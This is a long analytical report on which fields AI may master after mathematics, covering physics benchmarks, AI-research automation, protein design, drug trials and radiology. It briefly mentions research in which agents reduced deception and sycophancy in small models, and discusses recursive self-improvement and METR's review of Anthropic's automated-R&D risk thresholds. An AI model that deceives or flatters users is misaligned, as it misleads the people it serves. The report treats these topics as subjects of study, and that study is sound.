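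The best models now do much better. In the autumn of 2026, the top model had a score of 75.5% on *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents. Models have done less well on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models earned 65% of the available marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that even the two newest leading models did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When SemiAnalysis launched *GDPx* that month, the best model scored 12% on its 206 deliberately difficult tasks, which come from 11 fields, including law, finance and biology.

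So training without an automatic checker works, but not yet as well as training with one. But checkability doesn't fully explain how well AI does in a subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics on Epoch's scale and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Work in both subjects is easy to check compared with work in most professions, so the difference presumably reflects what each company chose to work on.

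### Which fields should follow soon and which late

The table shows how eight fields rate on the five features that favour AI in mathematics. The ratings are judgements. The predictions cover the order in which AI will reach expert level in these fields, not how many years it will take.

| Field | A machine can check results | Text states the whole problem | No experiments or private data | Attempts are cheap | One success outweighs failures | Prediction |
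|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Good: tests run in seconds, but miss some faults | Fair: customers forget requirements | Good: much code is public | Good: a computer can copy and reset a project | Fair: one working version is enough, but users suffer from its faults | Soon |
| Theoretical physics | Fair: a program can check the algebra, but not whether nature agrees | Good: theories consist of equations | Good: most theorists use published work | Good: they need only computing | Good: a failed calculation harms nobody | Soon |
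| Chip design | Good: simulators and proofs test circuits | Good: engineers write exact specifications | Poor: companies keep designs secret | Fair: simulation is cheap, manufacture is not | Good: a factory needs one good design | Soon, inside companies that own the data |
| AI research | Fair: test scores measure a change, but can mislead | Fair: the goal is often vague | Fair: experiments run on computers, but companies hide results | Fair: large training runs cost millions | Good: one better method repays many failures | Soon for small experiments, later for choosing a direction |
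| Laboratory biology | Fair: measurements settle narrow questions | Fair: papers leave out practical know-how | Poor: cells and animals are essential | Poor: each attempt takes days or months | Good: one drug can pay for many failures | Middle: ideas soon, confirmed results later |
| Law | Poor: lawyers disagree, and courts take years | Poor: clients leave out facts | Poor: case files are confidential | Fair: drafts are cheap, trials are not | Poor: every client needs a good result | Middle for documents, late for advice and trials |
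| Clinical medicine | Poor: outcomes take months and have many causes | Poor: doctors have to examine the patient | Poor: records are private | Poor: nobody can treat a patient twice from the same start | Poor: one mistake can kill | Late, except for written questions and images |
| History | Poor: no program can judge an interpretation | Fair: sources are texts, but many exist only on paper | Poor: archives hold unpublished material | Good: a new draft costs little | Fair: one good book is enough, but someone has to recognise it | Late |

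The first column should count most, because making many attempts quickly is of little use to anyone who can't tell which one succeeded. History therefore comes late, even though a model can write a thousand interpretations of the same event in an afternoon. Law should come before history because of money, which the table leaves out. Companies are already paying lawyers to write marking criteria and build simulated offices, and few will pay historians to do the same.

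If AI reaches expert level in law or history at about the same time as in chip design, Wei's law is a poor guide, and people in the lower rows have less time than the table suggests.

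## The fields closest to mathematics: theoretical physics and AI research

Theoretical physics and AI research share most of the features that made mathematics easy for AI. If AI's success in mathematics doesn't carry over to these two fields, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to law or medicine. Lawyers and doctors can conclude less if it does carry over, because their work has few of those features.

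### Fifty unpublished problems

Theoretical physicists build mathematical theories of the physical world and calculate what follows from them. Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju, a professor at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, asked a leading model to do a calculation that he had finished but never published, so that it could not have memorised the answer. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

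Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting set of 50. Each problem had to come from current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors found unpublished results in their notes. More often, they altered a calculation from one of their recent papers enough to change the answer.

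For example, one published paper calculated the Page time, the point in a black hole's evaporation after which information starts to come out, for a five-dimensional setup. The problem is to calculate it in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations are badly behaved. Raju, an author of the original paper, needed about a day. He and his colleagues think that very few other people could have done it before AI agents existed, and that those few would have needed several days.

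Five AI agents tried all 50 problems without hints. When an answer was a formula, the organisers asked for its value for particular inputs so that a program could mark it. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, while two Chinese models with downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Astra's run cost $116, about $2.33 a problem. Without web search, Astra and Opus still solved 46 each, which suggests that they have memorised much of the literature.

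In a talk in September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. When the set was complete, Astra solved nearly 90%. Raju's team gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked it to find its mistakes, but Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The team went back to the specialists, who "time after time" found small errors in their own work, Raju told The New York Times (the article appeared in Russian as Chang's *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, 2026). After the corrections, Astra had 49 problems right.

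So the last part of the rise came from people correcting their answers, and the first part may be partly due to changes in the set, which was still unfinished in September. Each agent also attempted the full set only once. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked to the companies. None of this seems likely to explain a score of 98%.

The errors also matter because the answer key to a physics calculation is usually another physicist's calculation, whereas Lean can check a proof that no human could have written. Once the model is more reliable than the people who wrote the key, the test mostly measures their accuracy. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version of the test.

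The problem that Astra missed gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and the solver has to bend the wording of the question a little. Raju's team kept it because researchers do have to work out what lies behind imprecise data. The other 49 are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Physicists normally reach such a calculation only after they have chosen a theory, found a good question to ask about it and turned the question into something they can compute. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is nearly as interesting. In the experience of Raju's team, agents are poor at this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull.

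### Faulty benchmarks

A physicist who looked up AI's scores in the summer of 2026 would have felt fairly safe. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and 47% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of very hard questions from many subjects. But physicists who used the models in their work were much more impressed than that. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale by John Sous among others, had specialists go through six benchmarks to find out why. They repaired or removed faulty questions, fixed the marking and ran the models again. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the three sets written by experts are percentages:

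| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3 | 78.7 | 202 and 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and other matter) | 61.0 | 87.2 | 50 and 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3 | 87.5 | 70 and 54 |

The specialists examined 308 apparent errors across the six benchmarks and attributed only 19 to the model. In 194 cases the question or its official answer was at fault, and in the other 95 the marking program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. A CritPt question about a magnetic model didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

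The method favours the models somewhat. On four of the benchmarks, the specialists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they could catch unfair failures but not undeserved passes. Undeserved passes are probably rare, though, because a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong answer in the key. The scores before and after the review also cover different questions. The best evidence comes from CritPt, where Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions in their original wording when the specialists marked its answers against solutions they had worked out themselves.

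The published scores made AI's performance in physics look further behind its performance in mathematics than it was. A low benchmark score may therefore give people in other professions false comfort, especially in subjects where nobody has checked the answer key this thoroughly.

Ansari and colleagues also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of system that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems.

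*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives a likely reason: the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange pattern in how electrons conduct electricity in a strong magnetic field. No computer could simulate that many interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their joint state that had the right symmetry, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Sous finds that AI agents on long projects still drift, forget what they have established and struggle to pick a worthwhile next step.

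### A flood of papers

Physicists have still taken up AI quickly. Earlier in 2026, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation, which he describes in Anthropic's *vibe physics*. The work produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. Claude was tireless but sloppy, and Schwartz had to use his own expertise to judge whether its work was right. In October a Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers in Raju's set, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

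The Chinese news site Huxiu retold Kagan-Kans's reporting in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) ("Mathematics has fallen to AI. How long can physics hold out?"). From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers to hep-th, the high-energy theory section of the preprint site arXiv, than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual increase in the previous 20 years was 8%. Schwartz thinks that many of the new papers are badly written but that the science in them is probably sound, though nobody has time to read them all to be sure.

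None of these papers reports a major discovery that physicists credit to AI. Mathematics had its first such discovery in May, with the unit distance problem. A 30% rise in output shows that AI has made calculation and writing easier, as one would expect from the scores on Raju's problems.

Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students until he has a better idea of what they would face. Students used to establish themselves by doing long calculations, which, according to Karch, also helped them understand the underlying concepts. Chandra and colleagues point out that, until recently, some of their 50 problems would have made good first projects for a student. Supervisors can still set them as exercises, but students no longer get an original result from them. Physics has therefore run into the difficulty with doctorates that Saunders described in mathematics, and it did so before AI had made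 any great discovery in the field.

According to Huxiu, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says some physicists he knows think AI's progress in physics is 6 to 12 months behind its progress in mathematics. This is the most specific estimate of the gap, but it is an informal, secondhand guess with no definition of what AI would have to achieve in physics. Aaronson himself thinks mathematics and programming went first because their answers can be checked.

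Schwartz predicts that by the summer of 2027 AI will take most of the creative steps itself and write papers from start to finish, and that a year later physicists won't be able to follow what it is doing.

### Yang–Mills theory and quantum gravity

In October OpenAI announced a result that could count as either mathematics or physics. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. It was good enough for physicists, as the physics blog 4gravitons explains, but mathematicians wanted a proof that the quantum version exists as a consistent mathematical object. An OpenAI model proved this in four dimensions for the pure theory, which leaves out ordinary matter, in a proof of 1,147 pages. A group of physicists and mathematicians led by the Nobel laureate David Gross reviewed the machine-checkable version and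 found it correct. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, a proof that the theory's particles have a minimum mass, is still open.

If this result counts as physics, AI's success in physics came less than two months after the Navier–Stokes proof. But most physicists were indifferent, because the result confirmed something they had assumed for decades. Karch wrote that no physicist cared. It makes more sense to count the result as another success in mathematics, because it has a precise statement and a checker, and it reveals nothing new about how nature behaves.

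Quantum gravity is about as far from that as theoretical physics gets. General relativity describes gravity, and quantum mechanics describes the other three forces, but the two conflict in places such as the inside of a black hole. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile them. String theory, the leading candidate, allows perhaps 10^500 different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them. To observe gravity's quantum effects directly, physicists would need an accelerator about a million billion times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, which with today's technology would have a radius of hundreds of light years.

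An AI could therefore produce a beautiful theory that agrees with every measurement so far, and physicists still could not tell whether it was true. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told The New York Times that theories have to be tested against nature, because even a perfectly consistent one can be wrong. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contrasted this with mathematics, saying that nobody can hand him a certificate from a machine that says "here is the theory of quantum gravity".

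Physicists can still reject a bad theory without an experiment. On 25 November a Stanford physicist posted a paper that proposed a quantum theory of gravity and credited help from GPT-6 Astra. The physicist had worked on parts of it with the model for months, using about 400 million tokens. The paper spread widely online, and OpenAI's chief executive shared it. A day later the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim published a reply, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). The Stanford paper starts from general relativity and turns its quantities into quantum ones, an approach that stalled in the 1980s. The order in which you multiply two quantities can change the result in quantum theory but not in classical physics, so one classical theory leads to several incompatible quantum theories, and none is guaranteed to reproduce general relativity. Oppenheim found that the paper sidesteps some of the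 old problems and leaves out or assumes away the rest. He still thinks AI will probably get to quantum gravity eventually.

Reviewers like Oppenheim are an imperfect check, like those developers already face in law and medicine. They can reject many wrong theories, but if several survive, they can only choose among them by taste. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a reply to a forecast by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, similarly argues that academic physics doesn't simply hire whoever does the best research, because "the best research is not obvious". If that is right, a better AI would not automatically take over the field, since physicists would still disagree about what it should work on.

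### Why Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics

AI researchers look for ways to make models more capable, or to get the same ability with less computing. They change a model's design, data or training, then run an experiment to see whether the result improves. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, written in November, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks this work will follow mathematics closely. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

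His argument has five steps:

1. AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. When someone can state a problem precisely and check the answer, progress can be extremely fast.
2. AI did this without being able to ask deep questions or open new areas of mathematics, an ability for which the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence so far.
3. That weakness matters a lot in mathematics, because mathematicians mainly want understanding. The concept of a group is worth far more to them than the exact answer to the unit distance problem.
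4. It matters much less in AI research. Companies want whatever trains models more efficiently, whether or not anyone understands why it works, and the past 15 years of progress have needed little new theory. Solving thousands of well-posed problems would therefore be worth far more there than in mathematics.
5. Once AI does the research, a single year could bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. AI would then match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

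Patel supports the claim about theory with the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but several of them already knew that its central component, attention, was useful. Attention lets a model relate any part of a text to any other. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field needed somebody to combine known ideas and keep trying until they worked, which is how AI has solved many problems in mathematics.

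Physics is a useful test of the claim that well-posed problems are worth more in some fields than in others. Agents can now do almost any calculation that a physicist can state, and no great discovery has followed. If Patel is right, physics differs from AI research in how quickly researchers can find out whether an idea works. A physicist with a new theory of gravity may never find out whether it is correct, whereas an AI researcher with a new training method can often test it on a small model in days. But a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and a large training run costs millions of dollars.

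### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a small METR team that studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team examined data on Anthropic's computing, staff numbers, employee surveys and models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help.

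On the simplest reading of these figures, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help, and AI added the other 0.8. However, the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the overall range as about 1.3 to 3, and the baseline as the period from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again.)

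Part of the estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose points don't each represent the same amount of progress. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, which doesn't mean that Anthropic's researchers get twice as much done, let alone that AI could do the research without them.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret the redacted evidence.

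Anthropic's own estimates are a little more cautious. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be more than two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

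Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Both figures show that the companies use their own models heavily, but they are weaker evidence of what that use achieves. The 26% may be the easier work, and a researcher can use $7,000 worth of agents a day without getting useful results.

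This evidence supports the first part of Patel's argument fairly well. AI is already useful in AI research, where employees give it well-posed tasks, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the evidence doesn't show that AI is close to replacing the best researchers, because Anthropic's progress could double while people still make every important decision about what to try.

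### Carrying out research and judging it

Two experiments from August 2026 suggest which parts of AI research might resist automation. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers, whose job is to make models behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they were assigned in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is what Patel's argument predicts, because human researchers had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it.

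The second experiment, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models can tell good research ideas from worse ones. The models had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so is higher. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that any model had this kind of judgement. When Sarah Wang ran the test again in November on newer models, two scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The test has too few pairs to show that models are getting worse at judging research, but the results show no sign of the rapid progress models have made at carrying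 out research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of test, which it calls shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. They know the question better than any reviewer and have seen which approaches fail. A companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, states the conclusion in its title. It points out that researchers often can't tell at first whether something has worked, and have to backtrack or try an unusual approach. The study covers only two papers, so it is early evidence, but it tests this part of the job, which most benchmarks leave out.

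Raju's team and Sous both say that agents in physics have the same weakness. Patel can reply that a company doesn't need an AI with taste if people choose the questions and thousands of agents work on them, or if the agents can try every idea. Trying every idea is affordable when experiments are small, but somebody has to choose among them when a single training run costs millions of dollars.

### Objections to Patel, and a longer forecast

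Patel answered some of his critics two weeks after the essay, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI every day at work, saw nothing like what Patel described and asked whether he had a real job where he did the same. Patel largely accepted the observation. He has argued for a year and a half that models are bad at learning on the job, and he says GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. He says today's models are worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks they only need to be very good at AI research, because that research would produce models that can do the rest.

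Accepting that reply means giving up part of the proxy premise. A lawyer who sees today's AI mishandle a contract learns little about an AI produced by a year of automated research. Likewise, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that AI was getting better at law, and would matter to lawyers mainly as a sign that AI research might be automated next.

Cindy Wu objected that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to decide what to measure and make sure the AI can't raise the score without getting better at the real task. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI. Mahmoud and colleagues ran into the same problem with their medical rubrics.

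Patel replied that AI research already has good measures. One is how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, which the first stage of training already tries to improve. Others could be how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He also argued that advances tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at producing text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

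The history is right, but it doesn't fully answer Wu's point. A training method can work in many fields even if the skill a model learns in one field doesn't transfer to others. Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, and it barely improved on healthcare questions. To build a good AI doctor with the same method, a company would still need medical tasks and a way to score them.

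Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of training data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This supports Patel's case more for the first stage of training than for the later stages, in which companies pay lawyers and doctors to write tasks and marking criteria.

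The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take much longer. On 27 November, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI's abilities will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, a decade after Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field. The two dates are not directly comparable, because automating all work also requires AI to do things that no expert is known for, but this difference is not enough to explain the ten-year gap.

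### Two lead times

How far AI's progress in physics lags behind its progress in mathematics depends on the measure. AI solved more than half of the First Proof problems in mathematics in February 2026. Raju reported a similar share for physics in September, although the mathematicians required full proofs and some of the models had human help. A month later, AI could solve nearly all of Raju's problems, and the gap on calculations had almost closed.

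It is still an open question whether AI's discoveries in mathematics foretell discoveries in physics. Mathematics had its first major AI result in May, and by the end of November physics had nothing comparable, so mathematics' lead is already more than six months. If the physicists Aaronson knows are right that the lead is at most 12 months, AI should make a comparable discovery in physics by about May 2027, roughly when Schwartz expects it to start writing papers on its own. In quantum gravity, AI could write a paper by then that physicists might still be arguing about decades later.

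The range is wider for AI research. Patel's forecast gives a lead time of about four months to a little over two years, counting from the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. The lower end looks too short unless models get better at judging ideas very soon or companies find they can do without that ability.

A student who began a physics doctorate this autumn will probably see the first of these gaps close before finishing. The second gap matters more to a law student. If AI takes over AI research and Patel is right about what happens next, law could follow only a year or so later, even though it has no proof checker and clients forget to mention important facts.

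## Fields that depend on experiments or human judgement

The premise that AI's success in mathematics will carry over to other fields is weaker where experts get their answers from a laboratory, a patient or a court. Biologists can usually settle a dispute with an experiment, though it may take years, and historians may never settle theirs.

### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. Biologists who use AI to design new proteins have mostly relied on models built only for that task, such as RFdiffusion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can do much of this work by reasoning and writing code. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how a new protein might fit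 against it. It then wrote programs to search for shapes and amino acids that would produce that fit.

OpenAI tested the designs in two rounds with Onava, a protein company. The figures come from a Chinese news report, Phoenix's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes GPT-6 protein-design preprint"). In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for every target. The second round was easier, because the model only had to redesign parts of antibodies that already worked. In that round, 70% of 182 new sequences for nanobodies (very small antibodies) bound, as did 66% of 272 fragments of antibodies used as treatments.

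RFdiffusion's developers had reported a success rate of 19% in their original paper, but the two teams ran separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough. On MotifBench, a computer test in which a model builds a protein around a given piece, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. GPT-6.2, whose designs were tested in the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

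A success rate of 11% is good enough for a biologist who can test many designs at once. If every design had the same chance of working, testing 26 would give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.891^26 ≈ 0.95). The number needed in practice varies because some targets are much harder than others. Still, whether two proteins bind is easier to check than many questions in biology.

Getting a protein to bind to its target in a laboratory is only the start of making a drug. The protein may still be toxic, fail to reach the right organ, or have no effect on the disease.

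### How much of drug development AI can shorten

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best current example of what happens next. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), which is developing the drug, used one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as the target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico says it usually chooses a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, after making and testing 60 to 200 molecules, compared with two and a half to four years for the traditional process.

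Then the company has to test the drug in people. In an early trial, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. That is encouraging, but each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients. The Phase III trial, which has to establish whether the drug works, will enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Insilico announced the start of the trial in July 2026, so the last patient can't finish treatment before the summer of 2027, and will probably finish well after that because recruiting all 320 will take time.

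OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, which presents a specialised model for the life sciences, puts the average time to develop a drug at roughly 10 to 15 years. By Insilico's figures, AI shortens this by one to three years. Even if AI could choose the drug candidate instantly, the rest of development would still take 6 to 12.5 years.

AI might help more by choosing better drug candidates. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so if fewer failed, patients would get more new drugs even if each one took as long as before. It is too early to know whether AI-chosen candidates fail less often. Insilico has nominated 31 candidates, and rentosertib is the first to reach Phase III.

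Experiments are the main limit on AI in biology, and laboratory work and clinical trials will probably not speed up as much as computational work. Robots can do some laboratory work, and Insilico already has an automated laboratory run by AI. But learning what a year of treatment does to a patient takes at least a year, and regulators are unlikely to accept a simulation instead any time soon. The mathematicians' experience is therefore more of a warning for chemists who design molecules than for people who run trials.

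### Radiologists as an earlier canary

Ten years before Sutherland's remark, radiologists were expected to be the first experts displaced by AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", and thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

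Ten years after the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology this year, 31 more than last year, and filled 97.6% of them, slightly below last year's 98.4%, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The US government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

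Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. AI has become good at some of that. By early 2026, US regulators had cleared 1,400 medical devices with AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*.

The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI system rated each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking anything suspicious. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*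 (2026) gives the underlying counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups. A 2023 interim analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to roughly 1.1.

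The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after that. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding them early would not have helped those women. Even so, the trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can do at least as well as two without it.

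### Why radiologists kept their jobs

A 44% cut in reading would not necessarily eliminate many jobs. In an essay on Hinton's prediction, the economist Joshua Gans notes that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and checking which scans a patient needs. If AI cut all reading by 44%, it would save about 15% of a radiologist's working time. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. With 25% more cases and 15% less work on each, a department would still have about 7% more work than before. The Swedish saving also came mainly from dropping the second reader, which most American clinics never had.

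The AI tools also do a narrower range of work than a radiologist. Gans cites an article by Deena Mousa, who explains that most tools look for one thing in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of tools and know which to use. Developers often lack enough labelled images to build tools for rarer conditions.

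AI detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every detection, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

Langlotz also thinks that a tool can be better than radiologists on average without being a good replacement for them. He gave Smithsonian magazine the example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Radiologists will catch some of the 5% that the tool misses, because they make different mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5%. In practice, people start to defer to the tool. One study found that even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them a wrong prediction.

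Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Private insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a single software fault could harm far more patients than one careless doctor could.

### What the surviving canary means

Gans thinks other professions should be more confident because radiologists have fared well. He argues that a canary may die of something other than gas, but if it is alive, the air is safe. That isn't always true, since some canaries tolerated carbon monoxide while the people around them fell ill. Radiology is still fair evidence against the displacement premise, because its central task looked unusually easy to automate and AI did become good at parts of it, yet the jobs remained.

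The weakness in this argument is that radiologists have kept their jobs through ten years of single-purpose AI tools, while the models that solved the famous mathematical problems are general-purpose. Radiologists have only just begun to work with general-purpose models.

For now, general models are unreliable at reading medical images. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that radiology was the hardest specialty for them, with an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.95 in neurology. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients and found that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists are prone to the same mistake but learn to keep looking. Sharma and colleagues chose cases that models were likely to get wrong, so their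 results don't show how often this would happen in routine practice. One of them works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on its unreleased cases.

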